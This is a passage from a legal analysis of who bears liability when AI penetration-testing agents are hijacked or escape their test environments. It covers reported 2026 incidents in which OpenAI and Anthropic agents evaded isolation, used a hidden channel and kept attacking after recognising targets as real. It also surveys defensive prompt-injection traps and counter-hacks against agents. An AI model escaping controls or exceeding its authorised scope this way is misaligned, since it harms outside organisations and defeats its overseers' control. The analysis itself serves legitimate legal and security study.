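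The supplier will struggle to find someone to sue. It can bring this claim only against "the violator", so it must prove that the defendant committed one of the offences, including the intent. The hijacker committed one but is missing, and the testing firm probably didn't. The supplier also can't use this claim against the maker for building the agent carelessly, because the statute bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

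California's computer crime law also allows civil claims, and its wording is wider. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) explains that the law covers knowingly causing access without permission, and that it defines access to include causing input to a computer. That wording fits a hijacker's use of an agent well. An operator that didn't know about the attack would have a good defence, because the offence requires knowledge.

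### What prosecutors say they will do

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the policy applies if the defendant's conduct was such research and the defendant intended it to be.

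A testing firm whose agent was hijacked meets the second condition more clearly than the first, because it intended good-faith testing but the attack on the supplier tested nothing. The policy has no effect on civil claims, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. The department can also change the policy without Congress. It has moved the 2022 announcement to its archive, but archiving does not withdraw the policy, and the department does not appear to have announced a withdrawal.

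Prosecutors may still look at more cases involving agents, because Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". But the word "illegally" limits the order to conduct that is already a crime, and an executive order can't remove the intent requirement from a statute.

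Officials had to explain how they would apply the law after several AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes. Patel added that the bureau could not punish people who "created something lawfully and then a criminal took it". Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific and promised to investigate anyone "associated with AI" who violates criminal law.

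Patel's remark is reassuring for makers and operators, but it is not binding policy. Former officials disagree about the law. Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, told Tucker that prosecutors could use existing statutes against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might make an example of one that caused substantial damage. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intentions to the company that ran it. Raj's view fits the CFAA better, for the same reason that Cohen and colleagues' argument fails. But even a weak case can be expensive, and a small testing firm might not survive a long investigation that ended without charges.

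### The UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Under section 1, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. This wording fits a hijacker, who causes someone else's computer to do the work. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so an operator who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find has no defence in not knowing which systems it would reach. The testing firm, by contrast, intended access only to the retailer's systems.

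Under section 3, a person who does an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will impair a computer can be imprisoned for up to ten years. But the person must also know that the act is unauthorised, so, as under the CFAA, recklessness about the damage is not enough on its own. The Act also gives victims no right to sue, so a British supplier would have to sue in negligence instead.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to information systems without right. Under its recitals, the directive does not impose criminal liability on someone who did not know the access was unauthorised, or on someone a company has assigned to test its security. National laws can go further, so an operator working in several countries has to check each country's law.

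The UK Act has no defence for researchers who look for weaknesses without permission but in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. The defence does not appear to have become law by December 2026. The testing firm would not need it for work the retailer had authorised, but might want one after the hijacking if its engineers found the address of the hijacker's server and wanted to look inside to see what the hijacker had taken. They would probably be committing an offence if they did so without permission or a legal power.

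## What have the 2026 testing accidents shown about harm to third parties?

In 2026, AI agents that nobody had hijacked broke into third parties' computer systems during security tests. The companies responsible for the tests, OpenAI and Anthropic, were measuring how well their own models could hack. OpenAI's agents strayed out of a closed test environment and attacked another company. Anthropic's agents attacked three organisations because of a misconfiguration, and in some runs they also strayed by continuing after they had identified the target as real.

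These accidents are only a partial guide to a hijacking. Both raise much the same problems of isolating an agent, monitoring it and warning the people it harms. But OpenAI and Anthropic have no outside criminal to blame, so their victims should find it easier to prove causation than the supplier would in the hypothetical case. Even so, as of early December 2026, no victim appears to have sued for its own losses. The lawsuits come from a state and from campaigning non-profits.

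### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several AI models, one of them unreleased, with their usual safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on the site. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

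Accounts of the attack's size differ, partly because they measure different things. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that has also sued OpenAI, alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated over a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report gives a much shorter time, under 13 hours, but this covers only the period between the agents' first foothold and their gaining administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

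The weeks before the attack matter more for liability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and had taken control of one of OpenAI's internal tools on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents moving through its network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to OpenAI's report as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). LASST also alleges that OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. Three days later, the agents began trying to get into Hugging Face's private data.

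If these dates are right, they are very strong evidence of foreseeability for a negligence claim. Negligence usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a claimant wouldn't have to show that OpenAI knew Hugging Face would be the victim. The same evidence is much weaker proof of a federal crime, which requires intent.

Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account at another service, Axios reports. California alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations, and that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though an agent can escape control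 without harming an outsider. In one case, the agents broke into OpenAI's own important systems.

### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration in a test environment supplied by Irregular, an outside firm that helps evaluate AI models.

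Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and asked them to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the most serious incident, Irregular had made up a target company whose name matched the web address of a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but did not stop.

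In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, assuming the registry was part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to go further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding the target was real.

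The first and second victims would have quite different claims in negligence. Anyone could easily have identified the first victim in advance by looking up the invented company's name. The second victim, a security company, was one of the organisations that happened to install new packages from the registry that day. A court that lets financial claims proceed only for an identifiable group, as the *Lone Star* court did for Heartland's banks, would probably be more receptive to the first victim's claim.

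Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It says that neither company knew about the open connection, and that either could have caught the problem by checking internet access before the tests, watching the logs live, or reviewing them more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A court would be unlikely to read this promise about engineering as an admission that Irregular owes nothing. Irregular is doing its own investigation.

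| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | OpenAI | Anthropic, using scenarios from Irregular |
| Who ran the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face, a Modal Labs customer, a user of another service, and others disclosed later | Three organisations, and perhaps others whose systems ran the package |
| The company's account of the fault | The models got around its isolation controls | A misconfiguration that Anthropic and Irregular both missed |

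A victim of Anthropic's tests could sue both Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular's environment had the open connection, and Anthropic didn't limit where the model could look when it set the task. Proving that one company was careless wouldn't clear the other. Their contract may decide which company finally pays, but as with the testing firm and the supplier, it can't reduce what they owe the victim.

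Anthropic's figures also show that Judge Hand's formula can mislead when applied to a single run, where the risk looks trivial because only about 1 run in 23,500 went wrong. Checking the network once would have protected every run in that environment. If each of the three victims lost $100,000, to take an illustrative figure, a check that would have found the open connection was worth up to $300,000, and it would surely have cost far less. A testing firm that runs its agent for hundreds of clients from one standard set-up is in the same position, and a court should compare the cost of fixing the set-up with the risk to all of them.

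The rate is weak evidence about hijacking, because nobody was trying to take over these agents and four of the six bad runs came from the same badly named scenario.

### Victims with weak security

Some of the victims had weak security. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. According to LASST, the attack on Hugging Face used leaked credentials. A defendant could therefore argue that the victim was partly at fault. In most American states a jury can reduce the damages by the victim's share of the fault, and a few states still bar the claim altogether.

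LASST and the California Attorney General's Office both object to making outsiders pay for their own protection. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other technology companies had signed a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority", and that LASST treats this as an attempt to pass on the cost of OpenAI's own decisions. The office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

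Their argument is strong for sophisticated attacks, because only the tester knows that one might happen that week. It is weaker for guessable passwords, since criminals try those constantly and a business needs to fix them anyway. A modest reduction seems fair where an ordinary precaution would have kept the agent out. The supplier in the invented case could face the same argument if the hijacked agent got in through an account that still had its factory password.

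### California's bar on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". That wording could cover a security agent's maker, model provider and operator.

Under the section, a testing firm could no longer defend itself by saying that the agent chose the target on its own. The section doesn't create a claim, so the victim still needs a legal basis, such as negligence, and has to prove each part of it. The firm could still argue that it had isolated the agent as well as any competent firm would have. The two arguments may be hard to separate at trial, because the section also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Evidence that an agent had behaved in a completely new way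 would bear on whether the firm could have foreseen the harm, even though the firm couldn't use it as a defence in itself.

A firm that blames a hijacker is arguing that the agent served a human criminal, which is almost the opposite of arguing that it acted autonomously. The section probably allows this argument, since it preserves evidence about other people's comparative fault. A claimant might reply that the hijacker only planted some text and the agent chose every command that followed, so the firm is still offering the banned defence. That reply has some force against a firm that blames the hijacker for everything, but it wouldn't justify keeping the hijacker's part in the attack from the jury.

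The hijacker's share of the blame may matter less in California than elsewhere. Each defendant there pays only its own share of losses such as pain and distress, but liability for financial loss is still joint. If a jury found the testing firm 40% responsible for the supplier's $600,000 loss and nobody could find the hijacker, the firm might have to pay all of it.

The supplier would first have to overcome the economic loss rule, which the section does not affect. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court did not let businesses recover in negligence for trade they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of the area. A company that loses customers because of someone else's escaped agent is in a similar position, although a hacked company can at least argue that the agent entered its own systems.

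### LASST's lawsuit

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge business practices that break other laws. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", meaning harmful code.

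The difficult part is proving knowledge. According to Lotz, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". For the first argument, LASST can point to a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. LASST says METR found that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But a company is normally treated as knowing what its people know. Because software isn't an agent in law, no settled rule treats an AI system's reasoning as the company's knowledge. Section 1714.46 doesn't provide one, because it removes a defence and doesn't change what LASST must prove.

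The second argument rests mainly on the June alert and the decision to resume testing in July. Those facts could show that OpenAI's staff knew agents had escaped inside its own network. LASST would still have to show that the staff knew the agents would enter other companies' systems, or had deliberately avoided finding out. The federal test for wilful blindness, from *Global-Tech*, would be hard to meet on the public evidence, because a company that investigates an alert and misjudges it hasn't deliberately avoided the truth.

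LASST also has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. That helps LASST, though OpenAI could say that briefing people about AI dangers is such a group's normal work. OpenAI could also argue that section 1714.46, which concerns harm "to the plaintiff", fits badly when the hacked company isn't the plaintiff.

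LASST is asking for injunctions and legal fees, but not damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The word "knowingly" may limit the order's effect, because OpenAI could lose control of another agent and say it didn't know. An order to check internet access before each test, or to stop a test after an alert, would be easier to enforce. OpenAI told reporters that the incident was serious but that the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

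### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and relied on different law. His first claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community. His second, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled users and the public about how safely it tested its models. Neither claim requires him to show that the state lost money or that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

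The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It says OpenAI broke its internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and then obstructed the state's investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

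California's courts have applied public nuisance law broadly. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held three companies responsible for helping to remove lead paint from old houses because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI can argue that, unlike lead paint that is still on the walls, a test that has ended leaves no nuisance to stop. The state's best answer is that if OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, another escape is quite likely unless its methods have really changed.

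According to Stanciuc, the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted every Californian who received a misleading assurance, they could reach billions of dollars. Hugging Face would receive none of this money, because civil penalties go to the government.

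OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also says OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. That last claim contradicts the allegation of obstruction, and it isn't yet clear from the public record who is right.

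It is a weak defence for a lab to say that other labs have the same problem, because a whole industry can be careless, as Hand reasoned in *The T.J. Hooper*. Common practice among AI labs may not be very careful. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

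The claim about misleading statements is the part of this lawsuit most likely to affect makers of security agents. A state could bring a similar claim against a maker that advertised its agent as safe to run on live systems while knowing how to hijack it. The state wouldn't have to find a hacked customer or work out who planted the text.

### Other claims, and the missing plaintiffs

On 28 September, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The request was part of a lawsuit that Florida had begun in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that at about the same time, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

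On 12 November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Like LASST, these plaintiffs are seeking an injunction even though the agents did not attack them.

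Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, calls Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and says there are "structural reasons" why it has not acted, but he doesn't appear to have said what they are. One reason may be that Hugging Face hosts the AI industry's models and does not want to sue one of the industry's largest companies. The losses may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, particularly for organisations that had not noticed an intruder. The law also discourages such claims, because the economic loss rule is an obstacle to a negligence claim for investigation costs, and a civil claim under federal computer crime law requires proof of intent.

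A private settlement is also possible, and would leave no public trace. The federal statute gives victims two years to sue, so Hugging Face could file until July 2028. Until a victim sues, no court is likely to decide who pays for the damage when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's system during a test.

### How the victims found out

| | Agents broke in | Who noticed first | When the victim learned whose agents they were |
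|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–11 July | Hugging Face, within days | By 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations it could reach |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, but could not say whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI was running hundreds of agents in the attack, but by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

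Anthropic did not learn of its incidents until at least twelve weeks after the earliest attack, which took place in April. It then contacted the victims quickly, three days after identifying the last incident, with a weekend in between. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Almost all of the delay came from Anthropic not reading the logs, so a rule requiring prompt notice after discovery would have made very little difference.

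Existing breach-notification laws don't help much either, because they generally place the duty to notify on the organisation that lost other people's data. In California, a business has 30 days after discovering a breach to tell residents whose personal information an intruder has acquired. Under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Hugging Face may therefore have had duties to its own users, but these laws don't clearly require the company whose agent broke in to tell anyone, unless it was already responsible for the data or became responsible by keeping a copy.

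A 2025 California law also requires the largest AI developers to report certain safety incidents to the state's emergency office. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It might not cover an agent that only steals passwords, and the reports it requires go to the state instead of the victim.

Negligence law may require a warning. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who realises that they have created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent it, even if they weren't careless in creating it. For example, a driver whose load falls onto a road at night can't just drive on. The rule is limited to physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to cover stolen credentials. There is a good case for doing so, because a warning takes little effort and the operator may be the only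 one who can give it. If the testing firm in the invented case discovers the attack on Monday and says nothing until Friday, the supplier loses four days in which it could have changed its passwords.

The client can avoid the uncertainty by putting a duty to warn in the testing contract. The firm would have to review its logs within a fixed time after each test and tell any outsider whose systems the agent had entered. The supplier might not be able to enforce that promise, but the retailer could. It would want to if it shares a network with the supplier.

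Openness does carry legal risk. LASST took much of its account from reports that OpenAI had published or taken part in, which a testing firm's lawyers will notice. American courts generally don't let a claimant use later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, but many do admit a company's report on what went wrong. A firm might therefore prefer to say as little as possible, but silence is also a considerable risk. In many places the time limit for suing doesn't start until the victim could have discovered the harm, and a jury that learns the firm knowingly kept quiet may be able to award punitive damages.

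## May a target set traps for security agents?

Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's agents only after they had broken in. A company that expects such break-ins can plant text or fake resources on its own systems to confuse, delay or take over an attacking agent. These traps work much like a hijacking, except that the company that sets them owns the system and the agent may have no right to be there.

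But the agent may belong to a lawful testing firm, because criminals and testers can run the same software. David's *ARTEX Honeypots* (2026) describes one example, ARTEX, an open-source testing agent that criminals also use.

### From detecting an agent to taking over its machine

The mildest trap is a decoy that only raises an alarm, such as a fake password that no honest user has reason to touch. Security companies call these decoys canaries. Tracebit, which sells them, ran ARTEX 59 times in an AWS environment. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes, according to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. Agents can learn to spot decoys, though. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one testing agent recognised open-source decoy systems 97% of the time when its prompt described the signs, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

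Other traps waste the agent's time. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that runs fake services beside the real ones. When an agent exploits a deliberate weakness in a fake service, Mantis adds a hidden instruction to the reply. In its milder mode, the instruction sends the agent into a fake file system where every folder leads to more folders. A person would soon see that the search was pointless, but the agents kept exploring. Mantis also has a mode that attacks the operator's machine. Across both modes, Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs, and the agents broke into the real system in fewer than 3%. The tests used very easy practice machines and models now long out of date.

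Companies now sell or use similar methods. Cloudflare began offering a comparable maze in 2025, according to Vervier's talk. In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reported tests of nine traps against seven models. With all nine in place, OpenAI's Astra model ran for nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. One trap was a fake penetration test report that described real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched, which helps against criminals but undermines a test the client has paid for.

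*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that sends each confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application in 5 of 40 tasks, down from 26. This defence could also mislead a lawful tester. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks that involved deception.

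A stronger trap makes the agent stop. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2024) catalogued 28 techniques for preventing, detecting or delaying attacks by AI agents, and reported success rates of up to 90%. Their follow-up, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), narrowed these to 15 and released CHeaT, a tool that plants them automatically. In their tests, the agent PentestGPT attacked each of 11 practice machines three times with the traps and three times without. It never got into a machine with the traps in place, although it also failed on the two hardest machines without them.

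Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried to build an agent that could avoid their traps. The most balanced version combined several filters and fell for a single trap 14.19% of the time, but it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless material it read. If the traps succeed independently of one another, an agent that meets ten has about a 78% chance of falling for at least one, so a lawful operator can't rely on the model to avoid them.

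Some of these traps exploit the model's safety training. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes hiding short passages on forbidden subjects, such as dangerous biology, inside a decoy secret. When the agent reads the passage, the model or its provider refuses to continue. Across five models, the share of runs in which an agent gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Tracebit offers this as an option in its product. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that the method works only on models with safeguards. Tracebit's later *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports a different text that also stopped a model modified not to refuse.

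Tracebit told its agents that they were red teamers, testers who act as attackers. A testing firm might give its agent the same role, so these results apply to lawful tests too.

The most severe traps run commands on the operator's machine. Mantis can trick an agent into opening a connection that gives the defender control, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried three testing tools and got all of them to run untrusted code. In late 2026 the security firm NebuSec built seven decoys to trap ARTEX. David reports that six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, and the seventh did so in all 8 of its runs. That container also holds ARTEX's credentials, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026).

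In *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (2026), Joensen, of the Danish firm Baldur, first used a milder trap, a false address record that pointed the agent back at its own machine. The agent began preparing to attack itself. Joensen then took control of the machine. According to Landymore's *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (2026), the agent at first suspected a trap, but ran the planted script after a series of fake errors made checking it look like too much work.

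### Where a trap becomes a crime

The researchers attacked their own copies of these agents, which is lawful. A company that attacked a stranger's agent would have a serious problem under the CFAA, the US computer crime statute. The statute's intent requirement protects the operator of a hijacked agent, who never wanted a break-in, but not the owner of a counter-attacking trap, who does want one. It doesn't help the owner that they can't know in advance whose computer the trap will enter, because Robert Morris was convicted under the CFAA even though he didn't choose the computers his worm entered.

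The target's owner has only a weak argument that the agent gave permission by opening the connection voluntarily, because an agent is a tool and can't give permission on its operator's behalf, least of all when someone has tricked it. The CFAA makes an exception for lawful police and intelligence work but not for victims, and no court appears to have accepted self-defence as a reason for hacking back. The Department of Justice has long advised victims not to enter or damage a computer that seems to be attacking them.

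The legal position of the milder traps depends mainly on where they take effect.

| Trap | Where it takes effect | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy that raises an alarm | Defender's system | Lawful |
| Endless folders, fake reports or an isolated copy | Mostly the defender's system | Probably lawful |
| Text that makes the agent stop | The agent's model | Untested, but prosecution seems unlikely |
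| False address that turns the agent on its operator's machine | Operator's machine | Probably a crime if the defender intends damage |
| Commands that give the defender control | Operator's machine | Probably a crime |

The third row is uncertain because the CFAA also forbids sending "information" that intentionally damages a computer, and damage includes making a program unavailable. A defender could answer that it only returned a file the agent had asked for. In the English case *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a former employee flooded a company with emails, and the court held that a company that accepts email does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its systems. A prosecutor could similarly argue that requesting a web page is not consent to receive one written to disable the agent, though it would be odd to prosecute someone for stopping an intrusion this way.

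### Attempts to legalise counter-hacking

The best-known American proposal was the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims a defence to criminal charges, but not to lawsuits, if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or study the attacker's methods. They would have had to notify the FBI first, naming their intended target, and would not have been allowed to destroy other people's data.

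Neither version reached a vote in the House. Critics argued that victims often misidentify their attackers, because attackers tend to work through other people's hijacked computers. A company that struck back might therefore damage a hospital's server or provoke a foreign government. A defence under American law would also not protect the company in a country whose law forbids the intrusion. Georgia's legislature passed a computer crime bill in 2018 with an exception for "active defense", but Google and Microsoft objected to the exception and the governor vetoed the bill.

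Even the Graves bill would probably not have covered an automatic trap like Mantis, because the trap's owner can't name a target before it goes off.

### The spring gun

Property owners have tried automatic defences before. In 1967, after break-ins at their empty farmhouse in Iowa, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and was badly wounded in the leg. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft, but a jury still awarded him $30,000. Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), reasoning that the Brineys could not lawfully set a gun to shoot a thief when they could not have shot one themselves merely to protect an empty house.

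A related objection is that a spring gun can't tell a burglar from a firefighter. California's Supreme Court relied partly on this in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), when it upheld the conviction of a man whose trap had shot a teenager. The objection applies well to traps for AI agents. Mantis partly addresses it by acting only after an agent has exploited a decoy, which Pasquini and colleagues consider reasonable evidence of malice. This protects a customer who wanders onto the wrong page, but not penetration testers, whose job is to exploit weaknesses.

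The analogy is weaker on harm, because *Katko* rests on the principle that human safety matters more than property, and a wiped hard drive is property damage. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lets landowners use milder devices, such as barbed wire, if they are reasonable and either customary or clearly announced. That seems a sensible rule for traps that only delay or stop an agent. Announcing a trap may even help stop the agent. One of the CHeaT traps was a note forbidding penetration testing on the machine, and the agent responded that it was not authorised to continue.

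Katko won even though he chose to enter the house, so it doesn't help defenders to argue that the agent chose to enter their system. A better distinction is that the spring gun fired as soon as Katko opened the door, whereas a planted command does damage only if the agent runs it, and the operator could have prevented that or limited the damage. This is a reason to make a careless operator bear part of the loss, but not to allow the defender to access the operator's computer. A counter-attack is worse than a spring gun in one respect, because the damage can spread to people who never entered the defender's system, such as other clients whose data is on the operator's machine.

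### The client's own trap

Suppose the retailer's security staff installed a counter-attacking trap last year, and the manager who ordered the penetration test didn't know about it. The testing firm's agent exploits the trap's decoy, as the firm was hired to do. The trap then takes the firm's cloud keys and wipes its machine, which costs the firm $200,000.

The retailer is mainly responsible, because it invited the agent in and could have switched the trap off. Letting the firm into its systems did not give the retailer permission to enter the firm's. The firm can argue that the retailer broke an implied duty not to obstruct the work, and may also have a civil claim under the CFAA. If the firm had left its keys within the agent's reach, a court could reduce any damages for negligence. If the firm bore a quarter of the blame, it would recover $150,000. The $40,000 cap in the invented contract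 protects only the firm, but if it protected both sides, the firm might recover at most $40,000 for breach of contract.

One contract term would settle most of this. The client should promise to disable, for the whole test, anything designed to run code on outside computers or take data from them, and to pay for the damage, without a cap, if it forgets. In return, the firm should promise to run the agent on an isolated machine that holds no other client's data.

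The term should treat milder traps separately, because a client may want to find out whether its decoys work. The client could leave the decoys on and give a list of them to one person outside the testing team, who would check the final report against it. Without that check, the client might pay $40,000 for a test that a fake report cut short, and conclude that its systems were safe.

### A trap on a neighbouring system

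Joensen describes how a lawful agent can easily reach the wrong machine. A company stops using a server but forgets to delete the address record, and the address later passes to another company. An agent told to test everything under the first company's domain then follows the old record to the second company's machine.

If the stranger's trap merely delays or stops the agent, the testing firm has little ground for complaint and should apologise and fix its scope. If the trap wipes the firm's machine, each side has wronged the other, but the stranger may be in the worse legal position. The firm probably committed no computer crime, because it didn't intend to enter the stranger's system, and the economic loss rule is an obstacle to the stranger's claim for investigation costs. The firm may have a claim under the CFAA, because the stranger intended to enter the computer of whoever set off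 the trap.

This result will seem unfair to the stranger, who had no part in the test, but it gives defenders a good reason to choose traps that stay on their own systems. The client shares responsibility for the forgotten record, and the firm shares it for not checking who owned the address. Another client whose files were on the wiped machine could blame the stranger for setting the trap and the firm for storing the files there.

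### A criminal's trap for lawful testers

In the third case, a criminal plants the trap on someone else's website to catch agents working lawfully. This happened to the retailer. The criminal isn't protecting any property, so even the arguments for counter-hacking don't apply, and the criminal is responsible for all the damage. If nobody can find the criminal, the loss falls on the other parties under the rules in the earlier sections.

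Criminals need little skill to do this. Vervier announced the public release of a fake login service and a program that plants many references to it in places such as forum posts and support tickets. Mantis and CHeaT are also free to download, and NebuSec has published its decoys in a public repository, *ArtexPot*.

Publishing such tools carries some legal risk. Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime. A decoy that takes over the visitor's machine is riskier to publish than one that only raises an alarm, because it has far fewer lawful uses. Using it even against a real attacker is probably a crime.

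## Will insurance pay?

In the invented case the hijacker is missing and the contract caps the retailer's claim at $40,000, so the retailer will probably turn to its insurer before it sues anyone. The testing firm will call its own insurer as soon as the retailer or the supplier makes a claim. Neither can be sure of payment, because insurers wrote most current policies with human mistakes and ordinary break-ins in mind, and some have begun to exclude AI.

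### Three policies

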